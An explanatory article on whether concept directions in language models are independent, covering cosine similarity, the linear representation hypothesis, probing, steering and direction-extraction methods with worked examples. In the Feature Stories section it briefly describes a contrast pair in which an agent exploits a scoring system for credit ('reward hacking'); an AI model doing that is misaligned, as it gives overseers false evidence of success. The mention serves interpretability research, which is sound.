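# Are concept directions in language models independent or entangled? Cosine similarity and the linear representation hypothesis

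## Directions, angles and four meanings of independence

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. If warmth has one direction and formality another, anyone with access to the model can compute the angle between them. Researchers use such angles as evidence of how a model organises what it has learned, but they disagree about what the angles show, partly because they mean different things when they call two concepts "independent".

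### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list, mixing in information from other tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the result. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It contains d numbers, and d is the same at every layer of a given model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, d is 4,096. For the two Llama models that Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, it is 3,072 and 8,192. A list of d numbers is also an arrow in a space of d dimensions, so it has a length and makes angles with other arrows.

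Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it to the activation. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Stories to Features* by splitting the difference between two average activations into each layer's contribution. The contributions added up to the original difference to within 1 per cent. Because layers add to the activation rather than overwrite it, an arrow that one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

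None of the d coordinates has to mean anything by itself. No operation on the residual stream singles out its individual axes, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so a concept may lie along any direction. In the middle layers of the models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, a typical concept direction is spread over the equivalent of several hundred coordinates.

The standard example of a concept as a direction comes from older models that gave each word a single vector. In those models, "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one direction represents gender across many words. In current models, researchers usually find a concept's direction by taking the average activation over texts that express the concept and subtracting the average over texts that express its opposite or lack it. The AI developer Anthropic used a similar method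 for 171 emotion words. Its researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each emotion, fed the stories back in, and recorded the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion.

### Dot product, projection and cosine

Nearly all analysis in this field relies on three operations, which can be shown in two dimensions. Suppose the direction for warmth is (4, 3), for empathy (3, 4) and for formality (−3, 4). Each has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5².

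The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For warmth and empathy it is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Dividing by both lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means an angle of about 16 degrees. For warmth and formality the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the two are *orthogonal* (at right angles).

*Projection* measures how far an activation reaches along a direction. It is the dot product of the two, divided by the length of the direction only. The warmth vector (4, 3) has length 5, so an activation of (10, 5) has a projection of (40 + 15) / 5 = 11 on warmth. Researchers use projection to read a concept off an activation, which is called *probing*. They can also add a direction to the activation to push the model's output toward the concept, which is called *steering*. Adding the warmth vector to (10, 5) gives (14,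 8), and the projections change as follows.

| Direction | Cosine with warmth | Projection before | Projection after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (4, 3) | 1 | 11 | 16 | +5 |
| Empathy (3, 4) | 0.96 | 10 | 14.8 | +4.8 |
| Formality (−3, 4) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A push of 5 along warmth moved the empathy projection by 0.96 × 5. The most useful way to think of a cosine is as the fraction of a push along one direction that shows up in the projection on the other. This arithmetic covers only the layer where the push happens, and much of the dispute depends on what later layers do with the altered activation.

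### Is a cosine of 0.16 large or small?

In everyday space two arrows picked at random usually have a sizeable cosine. In thousands of dimensions they almost never do, and the reason takes only a few lines. Take two random arrows u and v of length 1, so that their cosine is simply their dot product. Rotating the whole space changes no angle, so let v lie along the first axis, v = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates of u sum to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the expected value of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

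1/√d.

This *chance level* is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.016 for d = 4,096 and 0.011 for d = 8,192. At 4,096 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of earlier geometric findings, makes the same calculation and adds that the number of nearly orthogonal directions a space can hold grows exponentially with d. Near-orthogonality is therefore expected by chance in high dimensions, so finding it does not by itself show that training arranged the directions.

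A cosine similarity of 0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, which looks close to a right angle, and only 16 per cent of a push along one direction carries over to the other. But when d = 4,096, 0.16 is ten standard deviations from the average for random directions, which would essentially never produce it by chance. The angle measures how much the two directions overlap, while the comparison with chance tests whether that overlap could be an accident, so a writer who quotes only one of them can make the same number look like independence or entanglement.

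Values of this size are common in practice. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites. In Qwen3-8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, the median cosine between warmth (versus coldness) and the other 1,035 was 0.163. They chose their concepts for relevance to AI safety, and many pairs set something good against something bad, so this is not a random sample of concepts. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of whether models report artificially induced pain states, gives a smaller set of comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine of a pain direction was 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger, 0.00 with calm, and at most 0.03 with ocean, bread and music. The last three are within about two chance spreads of zero, as expected for topics unrelated to pain. But joy is closer to pain than anger is, which few people would have guessed. This is a reason not to treat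 a cosine as a rating of how similar two words are in meaning.

The yardstick 1/√d also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations point in some directions more often than others, which is called *anisotropy*. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the average cosine between activations from unrelated inputs in transformers, the architecture that language models use. The average was well above zero in at least some layers of almost every model tested, and at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models. Subtracting one average activation from another removes any offset they share, so concept directions computed this way avoid the simplest form of the problem, but they may still lie in a small part of the space. If they varied within only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the chance spread would be 1/√100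 = 0.1, and a cosine of 0.16 would be unremarkable.

The layers being compared also need to be stated when reporting a cosine. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for the same concept across layers of the same model. In all four models, the absolute cosine was about 0.5 between layers two apart and nearly as low as for random directions between layers eight apart. But one direction, built from risk-taking personas, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. For the others, comparing layer 10 with layer 18 would make directions for the same concept look unrelated.

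### Four senses of "independent"

Warmth and empathy make a good test pair because they usually occur together but differ. A hotel receptionist can be warm without knowing what a guest feels, and a doctor can understand a patient's fear exactly and still speak coolly. Someone who calls the two "independent" in a language model could mean any of four things.

*Independent in angle* means that the directions are orthogonal, or nearly so. Warmth and empathy are not independent in this sense, at least in Qwen3-8B, where Scherbakov and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.943 between them, an angle of about 19 degrees. The two directions are still distinct. The researchers estimated every direction from two separate halves of its stories, and for each concept in all three models they tested, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

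*Independent in text* means that the concepts are uncorrelated across some body of writing, so knowing that a passage is warm would not help anyone guess whether it is empathetic. This depends on the writing and can differ between condolence letters and hotel brochures. It does not follow from the angle between the concepts' directions. In the toy example warmth and formality are orthogonal, but if the texts gave the activations (1, 7), (2, 14) and (3, 21), the projections on both directions would be 5, 10 and 15, and so perfectly correlated. Kozlowski and Boutyline measure correlation and cosine separately. They take correlations from a survey in which people rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard, then compare them with cosines inside the model.

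*Independent in reading* means that a measurement of warmth doesn't change when only empathy changes. Plain projection doesn't meet this condition when the cosine is 0.96, and Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Measuring with a different vector can solve this. The vector (4, −3) has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 with empathy and 16 − 9 = 7 with warmth, so it detects warmth but not empathy, even though the two directions nearly coincide. But the signal is weaker. A push of 5 along warmth now registers as 1.4, which noise can more easily obscure. The vector that best reads a concept (a *probe vector*) therefore need not be the one that the model adds when the concept is present (a *representation vector*).

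*Independent in change* means that the output can be made warmer without changing its empathy. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, says that two features can change separately only if their directions are orthogonal. The table above shows this for projections at a single layer. Whether it holds for the text a model finally writes has to be tested, since many layers lie between the steered layer and the output. Some evidence on warmth and empathy comes from retraining models instead of steering them. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared three versions of each of three models on six automated measures of empathy, and the version trained for warmth scored highest in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Changing warmth did change empathy there, but retraining alters far more of a model than one direction,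 so the result cannot be attributed to the angle between the two directions.

A direction that detects a concept can also fail to change that same concept reliably. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) added directions that detect empathy to the activations of three models. Empathy scores tended to rise with steering strength, but only partially. After statistical correction, scores differed from the unsteered baseline at every strength tested in Qwen and at none in Gemma. Since a direction that tracks empathy well may barely change it, a warmth direction may not change empathy much either, however high its cosine similarity with the empathy direction.

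Researchers interpret these angles in roughly three ways. One view is that models store concepts nearly independently, by giving them almost orthogonal directions so that a model can fit in more concepts than it has dimensions. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) and many others call this *superposition*. Kozlowski and Boutyline argue instead that concepts are entangled in the model much as they are in human judgement, with cosines that correlate with people's associations and predict the side effects of steering. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine alone cannot show whether concepts are independent, because its value depends on a choice of coordinates that the linear representation hypothesis does not specify.

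## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers on every side of this dispute appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Versions of the hypothesis differ on how many concepts have a direction, whether the direction must be usable for detecting a concept or for changing it, and whether one direction per concept is enough.

### From word vectors to activations

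The idea grew out of the constant offsets in older word vectors, such as the one that links "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", a computer takes the vector for "woman", subtracts "man", adds "king", and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75 per cent on one test of such analogies but under 30 per cent on BATS, a larger test that came out two years later.

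A later version uses subspaces instead of constant offsets. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) with the *linear subspace hypothesis*, the claim that a language model keeps all its information about a concept, such as singular versus plural, in a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). This claim is stronger than the one about offsets in that it covers all the information, but weaker in that it allows more than a line.

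The current wording of the hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the input that a network might encode, from concepts such as warmth to much stranger properties. Many researchers also hold that these directions add together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), for example, describes a layer as holding a weighted sum of feature vectors. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) also divides the hypothesis into two claims, that every concept lies along a line and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts, and disputes only the first.

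### All concepts, or some

Lewis Smith pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that the 2022 wording has a *strong* reading, in which all the features a network uses are directions, and a *weak* reading, in which some are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, and thinks that finding more individual directions adds little support for the strong one. In one of the essay's examples, a network can move a chess knight legally without having any direction that represents the rule, because the knowledge may exist only in a collection of computations that happen to produce legal knight moves.

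There is also some evidence about which concepts are represented linearly. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found a linear map from the representation of a country to that of its capital, but no such map from companies to their chief executives. Linear maps tended to appear when the two names in a pair often occurred together in the training data.

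### Finding a concept, reading it and changing it

Lee and colleagues summarise three notions from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) of what it means for a concept to have a direction. In the *subspace* notion, the differences within pairs, such as queen minus king and woman minus man, all lie along one direction. In the *measurement* notion, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. In the *intervention* notion, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output.

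At the last layer of a model, the first two of these are closely connected, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Call the final activation f. The model has an output vector u for every word. To get the probability of a word it takes the dot product of f with that word's u, exponentiates it, and divides by the total over all words. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

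log [P(queen) / P(king)] = f · u(queen) − f · u(king) = f · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The difference between two output vectors is therefore also a probe vector. The dot product of "queen" minus "king" with the activation gives the log odds of "queen" against "king". If "woman" minus "man" points the same way, the same direction works for that pair too. The derivation assumes that no further layers lie between f and the words. Lee and colleagues object that other papers cite such results to justify work on middle layers, which the results do not cover. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

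The intervention notion has a second condition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates as *causal selectivity*: adding the direction for one concept does not change the probabilities of other concepts' values. Park and colleagues require this only for causally separable concepts, those that can vary independently in the output. For example, adding a direction that shifts the output from "king" towards "queen" should not also shift it from English to French. This kind of independence is defined by changes in the model's output, without reference to the angle between the two directions.

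### Storing a concept and recovering it

The additive claim has a compact form, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write as

f = Az.

Here f is the activation, a list of d numbers, and z lists the strength of each of m concepts in the text. A is a grid with d rows and m columns, and its columns are the representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ. The equation expands to f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. Garg and colleagues call this *linear representation*. They distinguish it from *linear accessibility*, the claim that every concept has a probe vector b whose dot product with f equals that concept's entry in z, to within a small error.

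The toy vectors for warmth (4, 3) and empathy (3, 4) satisfy both claims. A text with warmth 2 and empathy 1 has the activation 2 × (4, 3) + 1 × (3, 4) = (11, 10). The probe (4, −3)/7 returns (44 − 30)/7 = 2 for warmth, and the probe (−3, 4)/7 returns (−33 + 40)/7 = 1 for empathy. Both readings are exact, although the two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.96.

Suppose the same two dimensions also hold formality, (−3, 4), which is at right angles to warmth. A text with formality 1 and no warmth has the activation (−3, 4), and the warmth probe returns (−12 − 12)/7, or about −3.4, instead of 0. Other probes would not fix this, because two dimensions cannot support exact linear readings of three concepts that vary freely. The equation f = Az still holds, so linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. If each text expressed only one of the three concepts, a non-linear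 rule could still recover it by checking which of the three directions the activation lies along. Garg and colleagues prove that a gap between linear and non-linear reading remains in high dimensions. When only a few concepts are active at a time, linear reading needs more dimensions than unrestricted decoding does.

### The Othello probe

The best-known test of the hypothesis used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no access to the board or the rules. It then trained probes to recover the state of each square from the transformer's activations. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear ones did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the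 hypothesis.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used probes on the same eight-layer model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

| Probe | States it distinguishes | Accuracy at the first layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
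|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The first figure in the table is even weaker than it looks, because always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game scores 61.8 per cent. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), made the same change of labels and found nearly the same rise, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent.

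Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the labels "black" and "white" and the labels "mine" and "yours". The translation reverses every turn, because black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A non-linear probe can make that reversal, but a weighted sum of coordinates with fixed weights cannot.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. To flip a disc, they added the corresponding direction to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the original study's more elaborate non-linear editing method.

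One objection is that redefining the concept could rescue the hypothesis from any failure. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this worry. Suppose a network that computes gravity contains a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two bodies. The neuron could be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. They concede that what counts as a natural feature may be subjective. In the Othello case, though, the steering result gives a reason to prefer the new labels beyond the fact that they make the probe work.

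### Concepts that need a plane or a curve

Days of the week are harder to fit onto a line because they repeat after Sunday. Engels and colleagues searched for such cases with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and looked at the part of the activations that each group accounted for. The groups for days and months formed circles in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the group for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

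A two-dimensional concept is not a counterexample if it can be split into two one-dimensional concepts, as location might be split into latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues call a representation *irreducible* if no rotation can separate it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Real data meet this definition only by degrees, so the researchers score how closely each group meets it. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three calendar circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

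They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. They also moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

A concept represented as a circle has no single cosine with another concept. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. "One day later" is therefore not a constant offset, as "man" to "woman" roughly is.

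Comparing the days with an outside concept is no easier. Suppose the projection of another direction onto the plane of the circle points exactly towards Monday, and the direction's cosine with Monday is 0.5. Measured from the centre of the circle, its cosine with each day is 0.5 times the cosine of that day's angle from Monday, which is 0.31 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.11 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.45 for Thursday and Friday. The seven values average exactly zero, so a researcher would find no relationship by averaging over the week but a strong one by testing only Monday.

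Engels and colleagues use an upper bound on cosines instead of a single cosine. Two subspaces are *δ-orthogonal* if every direction in the first has a cosine of at most δ, in absolute value, with every direction in the second. In this example δ is 0.5. The bound limits the overlap but does not show which days produce it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the points between the days on the circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were small, at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

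They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, though they note that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

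If they are right, the smooth curve through the seven points is partly the researchers' addition, but representing the days still takes a plane, and the problem with cosines remains. The experiment also includes a case where an angle and an intervention agree. The main direction for clock time is at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and moving within that plane barely changed the predicted hour.

Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that numbers in two-digit addition lie along a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found concentric codes for token position in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. In a concentric code, distance from the centre carries information. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two points on the same ray from the centre have a cosine of 1 whatever they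 encode. The recurrent-network result is weak evidence about transformers, which have a different architecture, but it shows that a network can learn a code that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

### What would count as a test

These exceptions count against the strong version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues argue that such exceptions can't refute the weak version, which says only that some concepts are represented linearly, because its defenders can always reply that the exceptions aren't among those concepts. They propose making each claim about a single model, layer, concept and dataset. A concept is then linearly represented if a linear map takes the activations to the concept's values with an average error within a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses that representation is a separate claim, which needs an intervention to test. For example, GPT-2 represents the days of the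 week in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

Under this definition, the Othello results no longer conflict. For the same model and layer, on the same held-out games, "mine or yours" passes with a tolerance of 2 per cent and "black or white" fails. But these results depend on the tolerance. At 40 per cent both would pass, and so would a rule that guesses the most likely state without using the activation, so a tolerance is hard to interpret without a baseline for comparison.

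The drawback of this remedy is that each result covers very little. Success in one model does not carry over to its successor, and two studies of "gender" may be about different concepts if one turns "king" into "queen" and the other looks at sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis use it to justify linear methods without testing it for the concept and layer they study.

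The definition also doesn't settle whether the circles count as linear. It allows a concept's value to consist of several numbers. A point on a circle is a pair of numbers, and Engels and colleagues recovered that pair with a linear map. The days of the week therefore meet the definition if the concept is "position in the weekly cycle", but not if it has to be a single number that rises from Monday to Sunday. Lee and colleagues classify them as counterexamples. Engels and colleagues accept calling the representation linear, because it lies in a flat subspace, and also non-linear, because that subspace has more than one dimension. This part of the disagreement is more about what "linear" means than about the models.

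In a reply to a reader of the essay, Smith agreed that the linear hypothesis is difficult to test experimentally in isolation. One complication is that the hypothesis is logically independent of whether people can interpret the features. A network might compute entirely with directions that match no concept a person would recognise, and a search that starts from human concepts would miss them.

### No version requires right angles

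The strong and weak versions, and the subspace and measurement notions, each describe one concept at a time, so they do not constrain the angle between two concept directions. The equation f = Az involves many concepts, but it does not restrict the columns of A. Linear accessibility requires the probe vector for warmth to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vector for empathy, but the two representation vectors may still lie close together, as they do in the toy example. The intervention notion requires that changing one concept leave separable concepts unchanged in the output. Park and colleagues connect this requirement to orthogonality only by measuring angles with a specially chosen inner product, the causal inner product.

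Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the hypothesis that treat a concept as an offset, as something a probe can decode, as a term in a sum, or as a subspace, and observe that none of these requires a notion of angle. For example, doubling one coordinate of every activation would change many of the angles, but "king" minus "queen" would still equal "man" minus "woman" wherever it did before. Researchers use cosines in the evidence they offer for the hypothesis.

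The angles also depend on which concepts a researcher lists. Smith imagines a model that stores colour and shape separately, with three values of each. Six directions, one for each value, describe it fully, but a researcher could instead list the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "red square". Suppose the six directions are orthogonal and equally long, and each combination is the sum of two of them. "Red circle" and "red square" share one direction, so their cosine is 0.5. "Red circle" and "blue square" share none, so their cosine is 0. Both lists describe the same model, and f = Az can hold with either.

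The idea that concept directions are nearly orthogonal is part of the superposition hypothesis, which is separate from the linear representation hypothesis. Finding two concepts 20 degrees apart is evidence against near-orthogonal storage, at least for those two, but not against the claim that each has a direction.

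## How a concept direction is extracted

Researchers estimate a concept direction from a model's recorded activations. They use several methods, which can give noticeably different directions for the same concept in the same model. The cosine similarity between two concept directions therefore depends on how researchers extracted them.

### Difference-in-means

The most common method compares two sets of texts at one layer:

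v = (mean activation over concept texts) − (mean activation over contrasting texts).

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and a researcher has four warm texts and four cold ones.

| Pair | Warm text | Cold text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 6) | (1, 1) | (8, 5) |
| 2 | (9, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 6) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| 4 | (5, 4) | (5, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Mean | (7, 5) | (3, 2) | (4, 3) |

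The difference in means is (7, 5) − (3, 2) = (4, 3). Averaging the four differences gives the same answer, so the result doesn't depend on which warm text the researcher pairs with which cold one.

If activations follow the equation f = Az, with the representation vectors a₁, …, aₘ as the columns of A, the subtraction gives

v = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + … + Δₘaₘ,

where Δᵢ is the average strength of concept i in the first set of texts minus its average strength in the second. If the two sets differ only in warmth, every other Δ is zero and v points along the representation vector for warmth. If the warm texts are also more empathetic, v contains some of the empathy vector as well. This is why researchers try to match the two sets in everything except the concept.

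### Semantic axes and trend directions

A semantic axis applies the same subtraction to single words. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, built such axes from older word vectors by averaging the words at each pole and subtracting one average from the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline do this inside language models, with ten antonym pairs for each of their 32 scales (good–bad and great–terrible, for example, belong to one scale):

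axis = (1/10) × the sum over the ten pairs of [f(positive word) − f(negative word)].

A word's activation in a language model changes with the context, so each word was put into four short prompts, such as a request to define it. The activations were averaged over all the tokens of each prompt, and the four results were averaged to give a single activation for the word.

A single antonym pair would be a poor substitute for ten, because the quality of the direction depends on which words are chosen. An and colleagues built 100 sentiment axes, each from one positive and one negative word, and used AUROC to measure how well each axis separated other positive words from negative ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The pair "good" and "bad" reached 0.924, but "happy" and "evil" reached only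 0.672. Averaging each word with its ten nearest neighbours raised the lowest score above 0.71.

Some qualities come in degrees. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, extracted trend directions from student essays that people had scored for traits such as content and narrativity. For every two score levels, they subtracted the mean activation at the lower score from the mean at the higher score. They then added up all these differences and scaled the result to length 1. If there are K levels with means μ₁, …, μ_K, each μₖ enters the sum with a plus sign k − 1 times and with a minus sign K − k times, so its total weight is

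2k − K − 1.

With four levels, the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. With three, they are −2, 0 and 2, so essays in the middle level don't affect the direction. A level's weight doesn't depend on how many essays it contains, so a handful of essays with a rare top score can account for much of the direction.

The essay question also affected the directions that Chi and colleagues found. Directions for the same trait under different questions had cosines consistently above 0.7 for language and narrativity, but the cosines were low or widely scattered for other traits, so the direction for "content" may differ from one set of essays to another. These directions come from the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, so they are not directly comparable with directions in the full activation.

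### Least-squares and logistic probes

A least-squares probe chooses weights w that make w · f as close as possible to a label, such as an essay's score. Chi and colleagues use a version called ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large weights:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the activations, y lists the scores, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the penalty. A logistic probe handles yes-or-no labels by modeling the probability that a text is warm as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b)), where b is a constant.

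Both usually differ from the difference-in-means because they take account of how much the texts vary within each set. Linear discriminant analysis, which Braun compares with difference-in-means, shows this most directly. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ is the covariance within the sets. In the table above, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 within each set, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The direction is therefore (4/4, 3/1) = (1, 3), and a least-squares probe with a constant term and no penalty finds the same one.

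The probe vector (1, 3) and the difference-in-means vector (4, 3) come from the same eight texts, but the cosine between them is 0.82. The probe gives less weight to the first coordinate because it is noisier. This separates the warm and cold texts better, with means 3.6 standard deviations apart along (1, 3) compared with 2.9 along (4, 3). But if the texts are well matched, it is (4, 3) that estimates the representation vector. A researcher who compares one concept's probe vector with another's difference-in-means vector is therefore comparing two different quantities.

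### Principal components of differences

A researcher can also look for the direction along which the differences between paired texts are largest, instead of averaging them. This direction is the vector w of length 1 that maximises the sum of (w · δᵢ)², where δᵢ is the difference for pair i. For the four pairs in the table, w points roughly along (4, 2.6) and has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the difference-in-means direction.

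The vector −w gives the same sum as w, so someone has to check which one points toward warm. Choosing the wrong one turns a cosine of 0.9 with another concept into −0.9. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the mean of the differences first, which removes the contrast of interest. The leading component is then the direction in which the differences vary most, about (4, 1.2) in the example. If all four differences had been exactly (4, 3), the subtraction would have left only zero vectors.

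### Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

The methods so far begin with a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder begins with activations from a large body of unlabelled text. It computes a list of non-negative strengths z from each activation f and rewrites the activation as a constant plus z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are dictionary directions of fixed length. If f̂ is the rewritten activation, training minimises

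‖f − f̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. After training, a person or another model guesses a name for each dictionary direction by looking at the texts that give it a high strength. Training doesn't ensure that warmth gets exactly one direction, rather than several or none.

Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that these dictionaries often miss a model's true features, and that difference-in-means can outperform them at detecting concepts and steering. Better performance is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the model uses the difference-in-means direction.

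### The Feature Stories pipeline

Difference-in-means needs matched texts for every concept, which used to limit researchers to a few concepts at a time. In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues published a pipeline called Feature Stories in which language models write the texts. The researchers supply only a one- or two-sentence description for each of 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist. The description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", for example, contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the scoring system for credit.

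Two language models then write the stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination. The model first invents a situation, then writes one story for each pole with the same characters and setting. This gives 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories per pole for each pair, and about 2.07 million in total. Generating them cost roughly $500.

The researchers fed the stories to six open models with eight or nine billion parameters. They dropped the first 50 tokens of every story, averaged the activations over the remaining tokens, averaged over the stories at each pole, and subtracted one pole's average from the other's. Averaging over tokens is called *pooling*. Chi and colleagues instead use only the final token of the input, and in most experiments Braun uses only the token that contains the answer to a question.

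The pipeline produces a direction at every layer, so researchers must choose which one to use. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the directions separated new stories best at layer 22, but steering at layer 19 produced the strongest expression of the concept. The researchers traced the steering result to the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The outputs of blocks 9 to 18 point against the concept's direction at the end of the model, and from block 19 onward they point along it. In the Llama and Gemma models too, this switch came within one layer of the best layer for steering.

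The directions might encode vocabulary instead of concepts. Word counts alone can distinguish the two poles in most of the English stories, with a median AUROC of 0.986. To test whether the directions depend on distinctive words, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and extracted the directions again. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but "universalism" fell to 0.91 and "utilitarian push" to 0.78. So most of these directions do not depend on a few distinctive words, although replacing 60 words cannot remove every difference in vocabulary.

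### The pair fixes the direction

The direction extracted for a concept depends on what the concept is contrasted with. Suppose the mean activations for four moods are calm (3, −4), excited (3, 4), gloomy (−3, −4) and anxious (−3, 4). Subtracting excited from calm gives (0, −8), and subtracting gloomy from calm gives (6, 0). Both are difference-in-means directions for calm, yet they are orthogonal. Subtracting anxious from calm gives (6, −8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first direction and 0.6 with the second.

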